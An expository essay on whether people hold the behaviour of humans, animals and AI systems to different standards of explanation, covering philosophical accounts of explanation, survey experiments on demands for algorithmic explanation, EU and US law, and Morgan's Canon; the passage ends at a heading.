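# Standards of explanation for human, animal and machine behaviour

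## What it means to explain behaviour, and what would make a standard unequal

To explain behaviour is to say why a person, an animal or a machine did what it did. Everyday talk, psychology, neuroscience and computer science do this by different rules. People who accept "she thought it would rain" as the reason a neighbour took an umbrella may reject the same kind of explanation for a chimpanzee or a computer program, and ask for something more. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether rejecting it is good method or prejudice. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions, so it helps to use a single case and keep the questions separate.

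Suppose a bank has money for one more small loan and two applicants, a baker with a modest, steady income and a decorator who earns more in a good year and almost nothing in a bad one. A loan officer reads both files and picks the baker. Another branch uses a neural network, a program trained on old loan records to score applicants from their files. Given the same two files, it scores the baker higher, and the baker gets the loan. In a laboratory, a chimpanzee faces two upside-down cups, one marked with a circle and the other with a triangle. For weeks the trainers have put a grape under the cup with the circle, and the chimpanzee lifts that cup. In all three cases, someone asks why that option was chosen.

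### Reasons, mechanisms and interventions

The officer will probably say something like "I want the bank to get its money back, and I thought the baker would repay." This is a reasons explanation, which cites what the agent believed, wanted or took to count in favour of the act. The best-known analysis is in an essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, first published in 1963 and included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argues that such an explanation gives a "primary reason", which consists of the agent's favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and the belief that this action is of that kind. Speakers usually mention only one part and let the listener supply the other. An agent can have the favourable attitude without ever thinking the action worth doing, like the man Davidson imagines who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint and finally does.

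A reason explains an action only under some description of it. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. His reason explains this single action as turning on the light, but not as alerting the prowler. Similarly, the officer, in picking the baker, may also have picked the applicant from the richer street. "I thought she would repay" does not explain the choice under that second description, which may be the only one a regulator cares about.

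*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that when Davidson wrote, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the officer did think the baker would repay, but picked her because she is a friend's sister. The stated reason would fit the choice but would not have caused it. Davidson held that only a causal reading accounts for the difference between having a reason and acting because of it. If he is right, an explanation that gives reasons can sound sensible and still be false. The officer's answer would then lack faithfulness, a match between the stated explanation and the process that produced the behaviour.

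We can easily use the same wording for animals and machines, saying that the chimpanzee wants a grape and believes there is one under the circle, or that the network wants the bank repaid and believes the baker will pay. Most listeners would take the statement about the network as a figure of speech, and some would say the same of the one about the chimpanzee. Davidson himself later argued that creatures without language have no beliefs.

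Someone who distrusts this talk may ask for a mechanistic explanation, which cites the parts of a system, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. In the paper's standard example, one nerve cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors, and the second cell's voltage changes. For the officer, such an account would trace the process from the light on the page, through the retina and the brain, to the hand that signs. Nobody can give a full account of this kind for the officer or the chimpanzee. A neuroscientist can give what the paper calls a sketch, a description with black boxes at the stages where the parts or their activities are still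 unknown.

The situation is nearly reversed for the network. The file becomes a list of numbers. Each layer of the program multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes them on, and the last number is the score. An engineer with access to the program can read every weight. But this may not amount to an explanation, since Machamer and colleagues also hold that a part can be understood only through its role in the larger process. Their example is the sodium channel in a nerve cell, which makes no sense apart from the signal it helps to generate. On this view, a list of weights also needs an account of what the weights do together.

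Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs, even for living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which identified a role for channels that open and close but did not specify the molecules responsible. Craver counts the model as a sketch for that reason. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better, or at least no worse. So someone who demands "the full mechanism" of the network cannot simply appeal to what science requires of explanations in general.

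On James Woodward's less demanding interventionist account, X explains Y if changing X would change Y. The change must affect Y only through X, as in a well-run experiment, and it is enough if it shifts the probability of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the test with a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. An explanation that passes the test shows how things would have gone had the starting conditions been different.

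This test applies in the same way in the bank and in the laboratory:

- Swap the two income histories and leave the rest of each file alone. If the officer now picks the decorator, steady income helps to explain the original choice.
- Make the same swap in the network's input and see whether the scores change places.
- Move the circle to the other cup. If the chimpanzee follows the circle, the mark explains its choice better than the cup's position does. If it still lifts the circle after the trainers have secretly removed the grape, then the grape's presence on that occasion was not what mattered.

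The same test applies to beliefs. We could falsely tell the officer that the baker's pay record contains an error and see whether the choice changes. Rescorla (2018) argues in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* that scientific psychology explains behaviour in this way, by specifying how it would have differed had psychological states been different, and he prefers this view to mechanistic ones. Franklin-Hall (2016) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that the test accepts psychological explanations as readily as physical ones, so "she thought the baker would repay" and an account of neurons can both pass. She also points out that early versions of the test could not show that a psychological explanation is ever the better of the two.

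What the test can do is grade explanations by depth. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, count "he was angry" as a real explanation of why a man lashed out, though a shallow one. They work the idea out with a plant whose height $Y$ depends on water $X_1$ and fertiliser $X_2$:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

Here $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is explanatory if, for some changes in water and fertiliser, the height would have changed by roughly $a_1\Delta X_1 + a_2\Delta X_2$. It fails if the plant gets the whole season's water on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would presumably still hold under that change and many others, so it would explain more deeply. Depth in this sense depends mainly on how wide a range of changes a generalisation holds under and how many of its implicit conditions it makes explicit.

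By this measure, "the baker's income is steady" is a shallow explanation of the network's score, because it holds for files like these two but may fail for a file unlike any in the training records. It is just as shallow when the officer gives it, because it does not show what the officer would do with a baker who has a steady income and two old defaults. Anyone who criticises the network's explanation as shallow therefore needs a reason to think the officer's is deeper.

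### Stances, levels and the question behind "why"

Two older schemes classify the ways of describing a single system. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer predicts from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer predicts that the thing will do what it was built, evolved or trained to do. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, credits it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and works out what such an agent would do. An observer can take any of these stances towards the officer, the chimpanzee or the network, but some take more work than others, and nobody will predict the officer from physics. The design stance works well for the chimpanzee, which will lift what it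 learned to lift, and for the network, which will favour files that resemble those of borrowers who repaid.

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) sorts questions about any information-processing system into three levels. The computational level concerns what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. The officer and the network might both rank applicants by their chance of repaying, which would make them alike at the computational level. They would still differ at the algorithmic level if the officer runs down a list of five questions and the network sums thousands of weighted numbers. "It is only multiplying numbers" describes the network at a lower level than "it is ranking applicants by risk", so the two statements are compatible, just as a description of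 the officer's neurons is compatible with saying that the officer is ranking applicants.

A "why" question seldom announces which of these it is after. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, analyses it as having three components:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact to be explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. Eve's offering Adam an apple can explain why he ate the apple rather than the pear, but explaining why he ate it rather than refused it requires his motives. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer, such as preceding events, standing conditions, a motive or a function. Relevance can vary while the topic stays the same. If someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven, "because the milkman woke me" is a good answer if they want the events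 that led up to it, but if they want his motive, the honest answer is that he had none in particular.

The same happens with the cups. "Because the trainers always put the grape there" explains why the chimpanzee lifted the circle rather than the triangle, but hardly explains why it lifted a cup at all rather than walking away. At the bank, "her income is steady" explains why the baker got the loan rather than the decorator, but not why the bank makes one such loan a month rather than two.

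In the chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen calls the term "explains" radically context-dependent. This need not rule out a common standard, even though each listener brings their own context. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, observe that a thoroughly pragmatic theory would have to claim that the contextual element remains even once we state the context explicitly. For the chimpanzee, the officer and the network, stating the contrast and the sort of answer wanted seems to remove most of that element. We can then ask whether two listeners, or one listener on two occasions, judged the same thing.

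### Three complaints in the same words

"That does not explain it" can mean that the answer does not help us understand the behaviour, does not justify it, or does not give evidence of a mind.

A listener who lacks understanding cannot see how the behaviour came about, or could not say what would happen with different files. A false explanation can easily make the listener feel that they understand. Machamer and colleagues recall that in 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea of George Gamow's, proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes into which the building blocks of proteins fit in the right order. The proposal made protein synthesis intelligible but was wrong. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an explanation of an AI system succeeds when the listener's resulting picture meets no contradiction in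 further cases. The paper treats faithfulness as useful but not necessary, and notes that people commonly accept one another's explanations without any guarantee of correctness. This is a sensible measure of understanding, provided that somebody looks at enough further cases. In the example of the friend's sister, no contradiction would appear unless another friend's sister applied.

Asking for a justification is different from asking for an explanation. Jacovi and colleagues separate "why did this behavior manifest?" from "why is this behavior correct?" The two questions are harder to separate for people because, as Davidson shows, learning someone's reason means learning that there was something to be said for the act from their point of view. He rightly calls this sense of justification anaemic, since a false belief explains an action as well as a true one. If the officer misread the file,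 the misreading explains the choice but does not show that it was correct. Still, an explanation that gives reasons provides this thin justification, and a mechanistic one does not. Someone who hears the officer's reasons and then an account of the network's weights may notice that this justification is missing and mistake its absence for a failure to understand.

The complaint about minds is mostly made about explanations of animal and machine behaviour. "The trainers always put the grape there" gives a good understanding of the chimpanzee's choice, and a sceptic may offer it to show that no thought was involved. Such deflationary explanations often take the form "it is just X". An enthusiast who rejects this one may still find it clear and accept that it is true. The enthusiast disputes whether it leaves out the chimpanzee's thinking. A listener's readiness to accept a reasons explanation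 also does not prove that there is a mind to have the reasons. Jacovi and colleagues cite Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 finding that people attribute human-like behaviour even to simple moving shapes.

### When a difference is a double standard

A stricter standard is a higher demand on one subject, whether or not anything justifies it. A double standard needs more. Someone who accepts an explanation for one subject and rejects it for another applies a double standard only if four conditions hold:

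1. Both explanations answer the same question, with the same contrast and the same sort of answer wanted.
2. Both are of the same kind: reasons against reasons, mechanism against mechanism, intervention against intervention.
3. The evidence for both is of the same quality.
4. No difference between the subjects bears on the complaint.

The last condition is the easiest to abuse, because anyone can claim that being human is the relevant difference. A difference has to bear on the listener's complaint, and the person who cites it has to explain how. Saying "He is a man and it is a program" does not yet explain this, but "I can ask him a further question and hold him to his answer" might.

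A customer might accept "I thought the baker would repay" from the officer, but demand to know what happens inside the network when told that it scored the baker higher because of her steady income. His two verdicts do not conflict, though they look like a double standard, because he accepted reasons from the person and asked for a mechanism from the machine. If he asked the officer for a mechanism, he would get a sketch with many parts left unexplained. (The equal opacity argument, that machines need not be more transparent than people because people are just as opaque, starts from this comparison of mechanisms.) If he asked about both what would happen if the income histories were swapped, he could get two answers of the same kind and compare them.

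One can still ask why he wants a mechanism from the machine and only a reason from the man. A fair test is to tell him, on equally good evidence, that swapping the income histories reversed the officer's choice and that it also reversed the network's. If he accepts the first explanation but rejects the second, then the question, the kind of explanation and the evidence are all the same, and whether he is applying a double standard depends on whether he can name a relevant difference. Similarly, survey evidence that people ask more of automated decisions shows a stricter standard, but it shows a double standard only if the people surveyed were judging comparable cases.

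The evidence for an explanation of animal or machine behaviour can be stronger or weaker than the evidence for an explanation of human behaviour. The explanation of the officer's behaviour may rest on one sincere remark in an interview, and the explanation of the network's on a thousand altered files. A customer who trusts the remark but doubts the files cannot justify this by the difference in evidence, because the evidence about the network is stronger. The evidence about the chimpanzee may be weaker. If the trainers tried only a dozen choices and never moved the circle, a critic who withholds judgement is being careful, and would be equally right to withhold it about a child after a dozen such trials.

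Which differences between the subjects matter depends on the complaint. Suppose the officer decides a few hundred applications a year and the network decides forty thousand, so that one bad rule in the network is applied across the country. That difference in scale is a fair reason to ask for more justification before the bank relies on the network's score. It is irrelevant to whether the customer understands how the network produced the score, or whether the chimpanzee, the officer or the network has a mind.

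## What people and laws ask of human and automated decisions

When asked directly, people want more explanation from an algorithm than from a person who makes the same decision. But they want a good deal of explanation from the person too, and the difference is smaller than talk of "black box" machines might suggest. Legal requirements are more mixed. Some rules apply only to automated decisions, others apply to any lender that turns down an applicant, and judges in many countries had to give reasons long before any part of sentencing could be automated.

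### How much explanation people want

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) offers the closest comparison. It opens with Eric Loomis, who received a six-year sentence after pleading guilty to driving a car without its owner's consent. The length of the sentence was based partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was at high risk of reoffending. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had made that assessment. Bonezzi and colleagues ask why people make this complaint about algorithms so much more often than about judges, recruiters and doctors, who also seldom show how they think.

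*Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describes three experiments that tested whether people demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans. About 200 people took part in each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, half the participants read that a car thief got five years in prison after a judge rated him likely to reoffend. The other half read the same story with an algorithm in place of the judge. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the judge or the algorithm should have to explain exactly what information went into the assessment and exactly how it was weighted. Finally, they answered whether it would be acceptable not to explain. The other two experiments used a recruiter who watches recorded job interviews and a radiologist who reads scans.

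Participants demanded an explanation more strongly from the algorithm than from the human in every case, though the gap was always less than one point. The judge averaged 5.17 and the algorithm 5.79, the recruiter 4.73 and the algorithm 5.66, and the radiologist 5.43 and the algorithm 5.77. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the recruiter's score means that participants, on the whole, thought a human should have to explain.

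By the previous section's definition, this is a stricter standard for the algorithm. The question was the same for both and concerned the process, meaning what information was used and how it was weighted. But each participant saw only one version of the story, so nobody had to reconcile two answers or name a relevant difference. The experiments also measured what people ask for, which may differ from what they accept once they get an answer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which people judged both human and automated decisions fairer when they got clear, individual reasons. The reasons also considerably narrowed the gap between the two. If this second-hand summary is right, at least part of the difference goes away when people get reasons for both kinds of decision.

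### Why a judge seems easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that people ask less of a judge because they think they already understand judges. Asking people to explain how something works can test such a belief, since they often find they understand it less well than they thought. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, gives zippers and speedometers as examples.

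In the procedure that Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) describe in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, participants first learn to use a seven-point scale from poor, middling and excellent sample explanations of a bow. They then rate their own understanding of something else, write out how it works as a chain of causes with no gaps, and rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists also overestimate how well they understand their own models, even linear regression. They also describe a related illusion, in which someone admits to not understanding a thing but assumes that the best experts do.

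Bonezzi and colleagues applied the method to decisions in three further experiments, each with about 400 people. Some participants rated how well they understood the way a judge (or an algorithm) assesses the risk of reoffending. Others had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

| Decision-maker | Claimed understanding, rated first | Claimed understanding, rated after explaining |
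|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing risk | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing candidates | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had not given an explanation rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, while those who had given one rated it 0.19 points higher. The difference shrank almost as much for the radiologist. For the recruiter it was still 0.80 points, so explaining did not entirely remove people's sense that they understood humans better.

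This fall in ratings may only partly reflect an illusion of understanding. Someone who rates their understanding of the judge at 5 may mean that they know the kinds of reasons judges have, such as a long criminal record or a violent offence. The writing task then requires a detailed account of the process, which is closer to a mechanism, so their lower rating could be an honest answer to a harder question.

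In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) compared how well people in China thought they understood a hospital procedure with what they actually knew about it. The 130 participants read about a hospital where either pharmacists or robots mix the drugs for infusions. Those who read about pharmacists claimed to understand the procedure better, at 5.24 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale. But on three questions about it, each with three options, the pharmacist group got 1.14 right on average and the robot group 0.95, a difference that could easily be chance. Guessing alone would give an average of 1. The questions covered rather narrow details, such as how many times someone checks the prescription, and participants may not have had these in mind when they said that they understood.

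Bonezzi and colleagues propose that a false sense of understanding comes from projection, in which people infer how someone else thinks from how they would think themselves, and that people project more onto those who seem similar to them. In one experiment, they told half of 400 participants that ordinary people are pretty good at judging who will reoffend, and the other half that ordinary people are very bad at it. Before explaining anything, the first group rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 and the second at 3.76. Their ratings for the algorithm did not differ meaningfully, at 3.96 and 3.99. Participants' sense of how they would make the assessment themselves also correlated more strongly with their claimed understanding of the judge (0.76) than of the algorithm (0.48).

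In another experiment on projection, some participants wrote about the fundamental ways in which they differed from a radiologist before rating how well they understood one. They rated their understanding at 3.25, compared with 4.17 among participants who had not done the exercise. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no significant effect, and after these exercises the radiologist no longer seemed easier to understand than the algorithm.

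This is good evidence that projection contributes to the feeling of understanding people. The evidence that projection explains the stricter standard for machines is much weaker, because none of the experiments measured both claimed understanding and the demand for explanation in the same participants. The averages are consistent with that explanation, but there are only three pairs of them, from separate groups of people. Of the three humans, people thought they understood the recruiter best and the radiologist least, and they demanded the least explanation from the recruiter and the most from the radiologist.

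The supplementary materials contain a test that links understanding to trust. Participants imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them for a job, and their trust in the decision averaged 4.05 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. In the researchers' statistical analysis, claimed understanding accounts for 0.44 points of this 1.17-point gap. They accept that the phenomenon probably has several causes.

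Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) provide some independent support from medicine in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, they found the same illusion about human medical decisions, and that this illusion made people more reluctant to use an algorithm instead of a human provider. Brief interventions that made people feel they understood the algorithm better increased their willingness to use it. The effect also appeared with real Google advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer.

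The same finding can be a worry, though, because it is easy to make people feel that they understand. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) report in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people who merely believe they could look up an explanation of an algorithm feel that they understand it better, even without reading anything. A company could therefore meet the public's demand for explanation by making one available, without the public learning anything.

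### What people will give up for an explanation

People may say they want an explanation but not want it if it makes decisions worse. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies of this with 2,475 participants. They asked how important it was for an AI system to be explainable (meaning that one can know and understand how it reaches its decisions) "even if it performs accurately". Across twenty applications, the average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 in representative samples of both the United States and the United Kingdom. Explainability was rated among the most important for reviewing parole and the least important for organising photographs.

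High stakes raised the ratings, and so did scarcity, as when a system shares out too few vaccines. In a smaller study, the researchers varied the two separately in the same five stories, and each had its own effect. It made no significant difference whether the system decided by itself or only made recommendations to a person. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a small study at a European university hospital, found a similar pattern for stakes. Its 29 respondents required more transparency the more deeply a system was involved in care, with the least for informing a patient and the most for deciding treatment.

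Participants in a study by Nussberger and colleagues valued explanation when stakes were high and resources scarce. But when they had to choose between an accurate system and an explainable one, they preferred the accurate one, most strongly under those same conditions.

However, two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019 suggest that the demand for explanation does not depend on stakes alone. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that each jury had 18 members, who heard experts and deliberated for five days. They chose between three systems. The first gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, the second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

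For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the system that gave no explanation, and 33 chose it for matching kidneys to patients. Only 9 chose it for screening job applicants, where most preferred the middle option. In criminal justice, where the stakes are about as high as in medicine, only 8 chose the system without explanations, while 15 chose the fully explained system even though it was less accurate than a human.

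The jurors valued explanations because people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and because others could find and correct bias in the system. A rejected applicant can use an explanation, while a stroke patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right. Much of the demand for explanations in the courtroom and at work therefore seems to be for justification and a chance to object, more than for understanding as such. Neither of these studies included a human decision-maker for comparison, so they show when people want explanations from machines, but not whether they want more from machines than from people in those cases.

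### Self-driving cars and chatbots

Nothing so far shows that people need a different kind of explanation for a machine, and *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they do not. Its 54 participants watched short animated videos of a blue car in traffic, for example turning a corner and stopping for pedestrians. Half were told that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only about "a car". All of them described what the car did and then explained it in several ways, including by its goal and by what influenced it. Participants mentioned purposes even without being asked, using phrases like "to let" or "in order to" in 38 per cent of the plain descriptions.

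Another 382 people then rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated it. This predicted the ratings better than anything else the researchers measured. Explanations written about a "self-driving car" did not mention noticeably fewer purposes than those about "a car", and they scored no lower.

This counts against the idea that people always want mechanical explanations for a machine's behaviour and reasons for a person's. It does not fully test for a double standard, though, because only the writers got different labels. The questions for the raters mentioned "the self-driving car" throughout, so no rater judged an explanation of a human driver's behaviour. A fairer reading is that people offer purposes for a machine as readily as for an ordinary car, and find them satisfying. They could still demand the weights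 and data behind an algorithm that sends someone to prison. A viewer who wonders why a car stopped has nothing to contest, and the car's purpose is usually obvious from the scene.

Most of the experiments on human and automated decisions date from before chatbots were common, and participants who read the word "algorithm" probably imagined something quite unlike a program that answers in fluent English. Because a chatbot can give reasons in the first person, people might project onto it in a way they otherwise reserve for other humans. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Bonezzi and colleagues' comparison that uses a language model in place of the algorithm.

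The closest evidence covers only machines. In spring 2023, Elsayed and Verheyen asked 80 students to explain how ChatGPT works. Afterwards the students claimed to understand it less well than before, as people do after trying to explain zippers. Another 90 students claimed to understand it better after reading a university's warning against submitting text from AI systems, although the warning dealt mainly with cheating and unreliable sources. People can clearly have an illusion of understanding a chatbot, but it is unknown whether that illusion is as strong as their illusion of understanding a judge.

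Attitudes have moved since the older experiments. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of one survey, before and after chatbots spread, and the share of answers in which people wanted a human alone to decide rose from 18 to 25.5 per cent. The survey asked about control, so it offers little direct evidence about explanation, but it gives no reason to expect that the demand for explanation has faded.

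*Position* (2026) reports a survey in which over half the participants rated truthful explanations of an AI system's actual decision process as essential or very desirable, which is a demand for faithfulness. Given a choice between equally accurate systems, participants often preferred one that reasons the way a thoughtful, informed person would. They even ranked a humanlike system that nobody could modify above a machine-like one that was just as easy to understand and that people could modify. Similarity to a person seems to be attractive in itself, as projection would predict, though the survey did not test that explanation.

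### What the law requires

Some laws require judges to explain their decisions. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that courts must give adequate reasons for their judgments under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. In the United States, federal judges must state in open court their reasons for imposing a particular sentence. Bonezzi and colleagues therefore overstate the law on judges when they support their puzzle by claiming that judges, recruiters and physicians have no obligation to explain how they make decisions.

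Courts do not always have to give reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns away most appeals without saying why. A judge who must give reasons has to state grounds that the law and the evidence support, but does not have to reveal everything that caused the decision. An appeal court checks those grounds without investigating whether something else influenced the judge. If Bonezzi and colleagues mean that no judge must disclose the psychological process behind a decision, they are right, but then they have to compare that process with the algorithm's process.

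Juries fit their claim much better, since they usually give a verdict without reasons. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man convicted of murdering a politician by a Belgian jury that had only answered a list of yes-or-no questions. The court held that a jury need not give reasons, but that the accused must still be able to understand the verdict, for example from precise questions or the judge's directions. The questions in this case were too brief and general for that, so the court found the trial unfair.

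The claim also holds reasonably well for recruiters and doctors. Private employers generally do not have to tell applicants why they were rejected, although an American employer facing a discrimination claim may have to give a lawful reason for the decision. A doctor's duty to inform patients mainly covers a treatment's risks and the alternatives to it, and seldom every step that led to the diagnosis.

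The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's appeal in 2016. It allowed judges to consider the secret algorithm's score as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it required them to explain the other factors that independently supported the sentence. It also ordered that such scores come with written warnings, including one that the company's trade secret prevents disclosure of how the algorithm weighs its factors. The court let the algorithm stay secret because a human judge, who had to give reasons, still decided the sentence.

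Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues note that an explanation of the decision appears in Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble, and that lawmakers had removed it from the binding articles.

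The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is similar to swapping the two income histories in the bank example. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

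Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes based on a machine's output. Where an AI system on the Act's list of high-risk uses contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The list includes hiring and assessing creditworthiness. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the systems on this list. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, people probably cannot rely on it before then.

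These European rights depend on whether a machine took part. If the loan officer alone turns down the decorator, neither Article 22 nor Article 86 applies, but if the network does it, at least one of them may. Similarly, the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which Bonezzi and colleagues cite, requires employers to disclose how an algorithm evaluates job candidates. The Act imposes no such duty when a recruiter evaluates the same videos instead.

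American credit law has taken a different approach since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone a loan to give specific reasons, whether a person or a machine assessed the application. *Towards algorithm auditing* notes that credit agencies usually comply by listing at most four reasons. The decorator could ask an American bank for such a list whether the officer or the network had turned him down.

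## Morgan's Canon: the preference for simpler explanations of animal behaviour

Morgan's Canon is a rule in animal psychology about which explanations of behaviour to accept, and it sets a stricter standard for animals than people usually set for one another. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) that no one should ever "interpret an action as the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if a faculty "which stands lower in the psychological scale" could account for it. The higher faculty he mainly had in mind was reason, by which an animal analyses a situation and acts on the analysis. The lower one was learning from experience that a certain act brings a certain result, which psychologists now call associative learning.

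### A dog, a latch and a rabbit

Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could let himself out into the road by lifting the latch of an iron gate with his head and waiting for the gate to swing open. A visitor watching this would probably have concluded that Tony knew how the latch worked, but Morgan had watched the habit develop. At first the dog only ran up and down a low wall, poking his head out between the bars to look at the road. Once he happened to put his head under the latch. He pulled back and began looking out somewhere else before he noticed that the gate was opening. After that Morgan always waited for Tony to lift the latch himself, and Tony took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to start going straight to the right place.

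Morgan appealed to the Canon here, but he hardly needed to, because the history of the habit is itself evidence for the lower explanation. A dog that understood the latch would presumably not have spent three weeks putting its head through the wrong gaps. Morgan got similar evidence by throwing a ball into a corner. For several days it bounced off one side, and Tony learned to take a short cut to meet it. When Morgan threw the ball against the other side, the dog took the old short cut and spent eleven minutes searching for it.

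What counts as "lower" is less clear in another of Morgan's cases. A terrier chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning, and the rabbit always escaped into a drain. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit. The writer who reported this credited the dog with concluding that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought that the sight of the rabbit had simply brought the drain to mind. His contemporary L. T. Hobhouse objected that the dog wanted the rabbit, not the drain, so it must have expected the rabbit to be there. Morgan replied that he had meant such an expectation all along. His "lower" explanation therefore included a belief about where the rabbit would go next, which many people would call thinking.

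### Why people pass and most animals do not

Some readers thought the Canon ungenerous, since decent people do not assume the lowest motive in a neighbour. Morgan replied that we already have good grounds for knowing that neighbours have both higher and lower motives, whereas the scientific problem is whether an animal has the higher faculty at all. He added that misjudging a neighbour does a social wrong, while misjudging an animal has no such practical consequences. This second reply concerns how to treat people, so it cannot help show which explanation is true. Anyone who sets rules for keeping farm animals would also dispute that reply today.

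In the 1903 edition he made the first reply part of the rule. A researcher may explain an animal's action by higher processes if "independent evidence" already shows that the animal has them. Humans easily meet this condition, because each of us knows our own reasoning at first hand, or seems to, and other people can describe theirs. If the loan officer in the earlier example has approved loans for a hundred bakers, habit alone could explain approving one more. The officer can still explain how to compare two incomes, which is independent evidence that the officer can reason about them, but it doesn't show that the officer did so on this occasion. Similarly, people can reason about locks, but they probably unlock their own front doors from habit.

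For an animal without language, nearly all the evidence has to come from behaviour, and a critic can apply the Canon to each piece of behaviour in turn. A chimpanzee might pass ten quite different tests, and the critic might find a different lower explanation for each. If the critic dismisses each result before considering the next, no result can count as independent evidence when the others are interpreted. The clause about independent evidence makes sense only if researchers weigh the ten results together and ask whether one higher process is more plausible than ten unrelated lower ones.

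Morgan also applied his standard unequally to humans, depending partly on how familiar they were to an educated Englishman. He compared the psychologist to a chronometer that has to explain other clocks by its own mechanism, and so expects a mainspring even where falling weights drive the hands. He thought such inferences were weaker when another mind was less like one's own, so he counted children, foreigners and the peoples he called "savages" among the difficult cases.

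### Clever Hans

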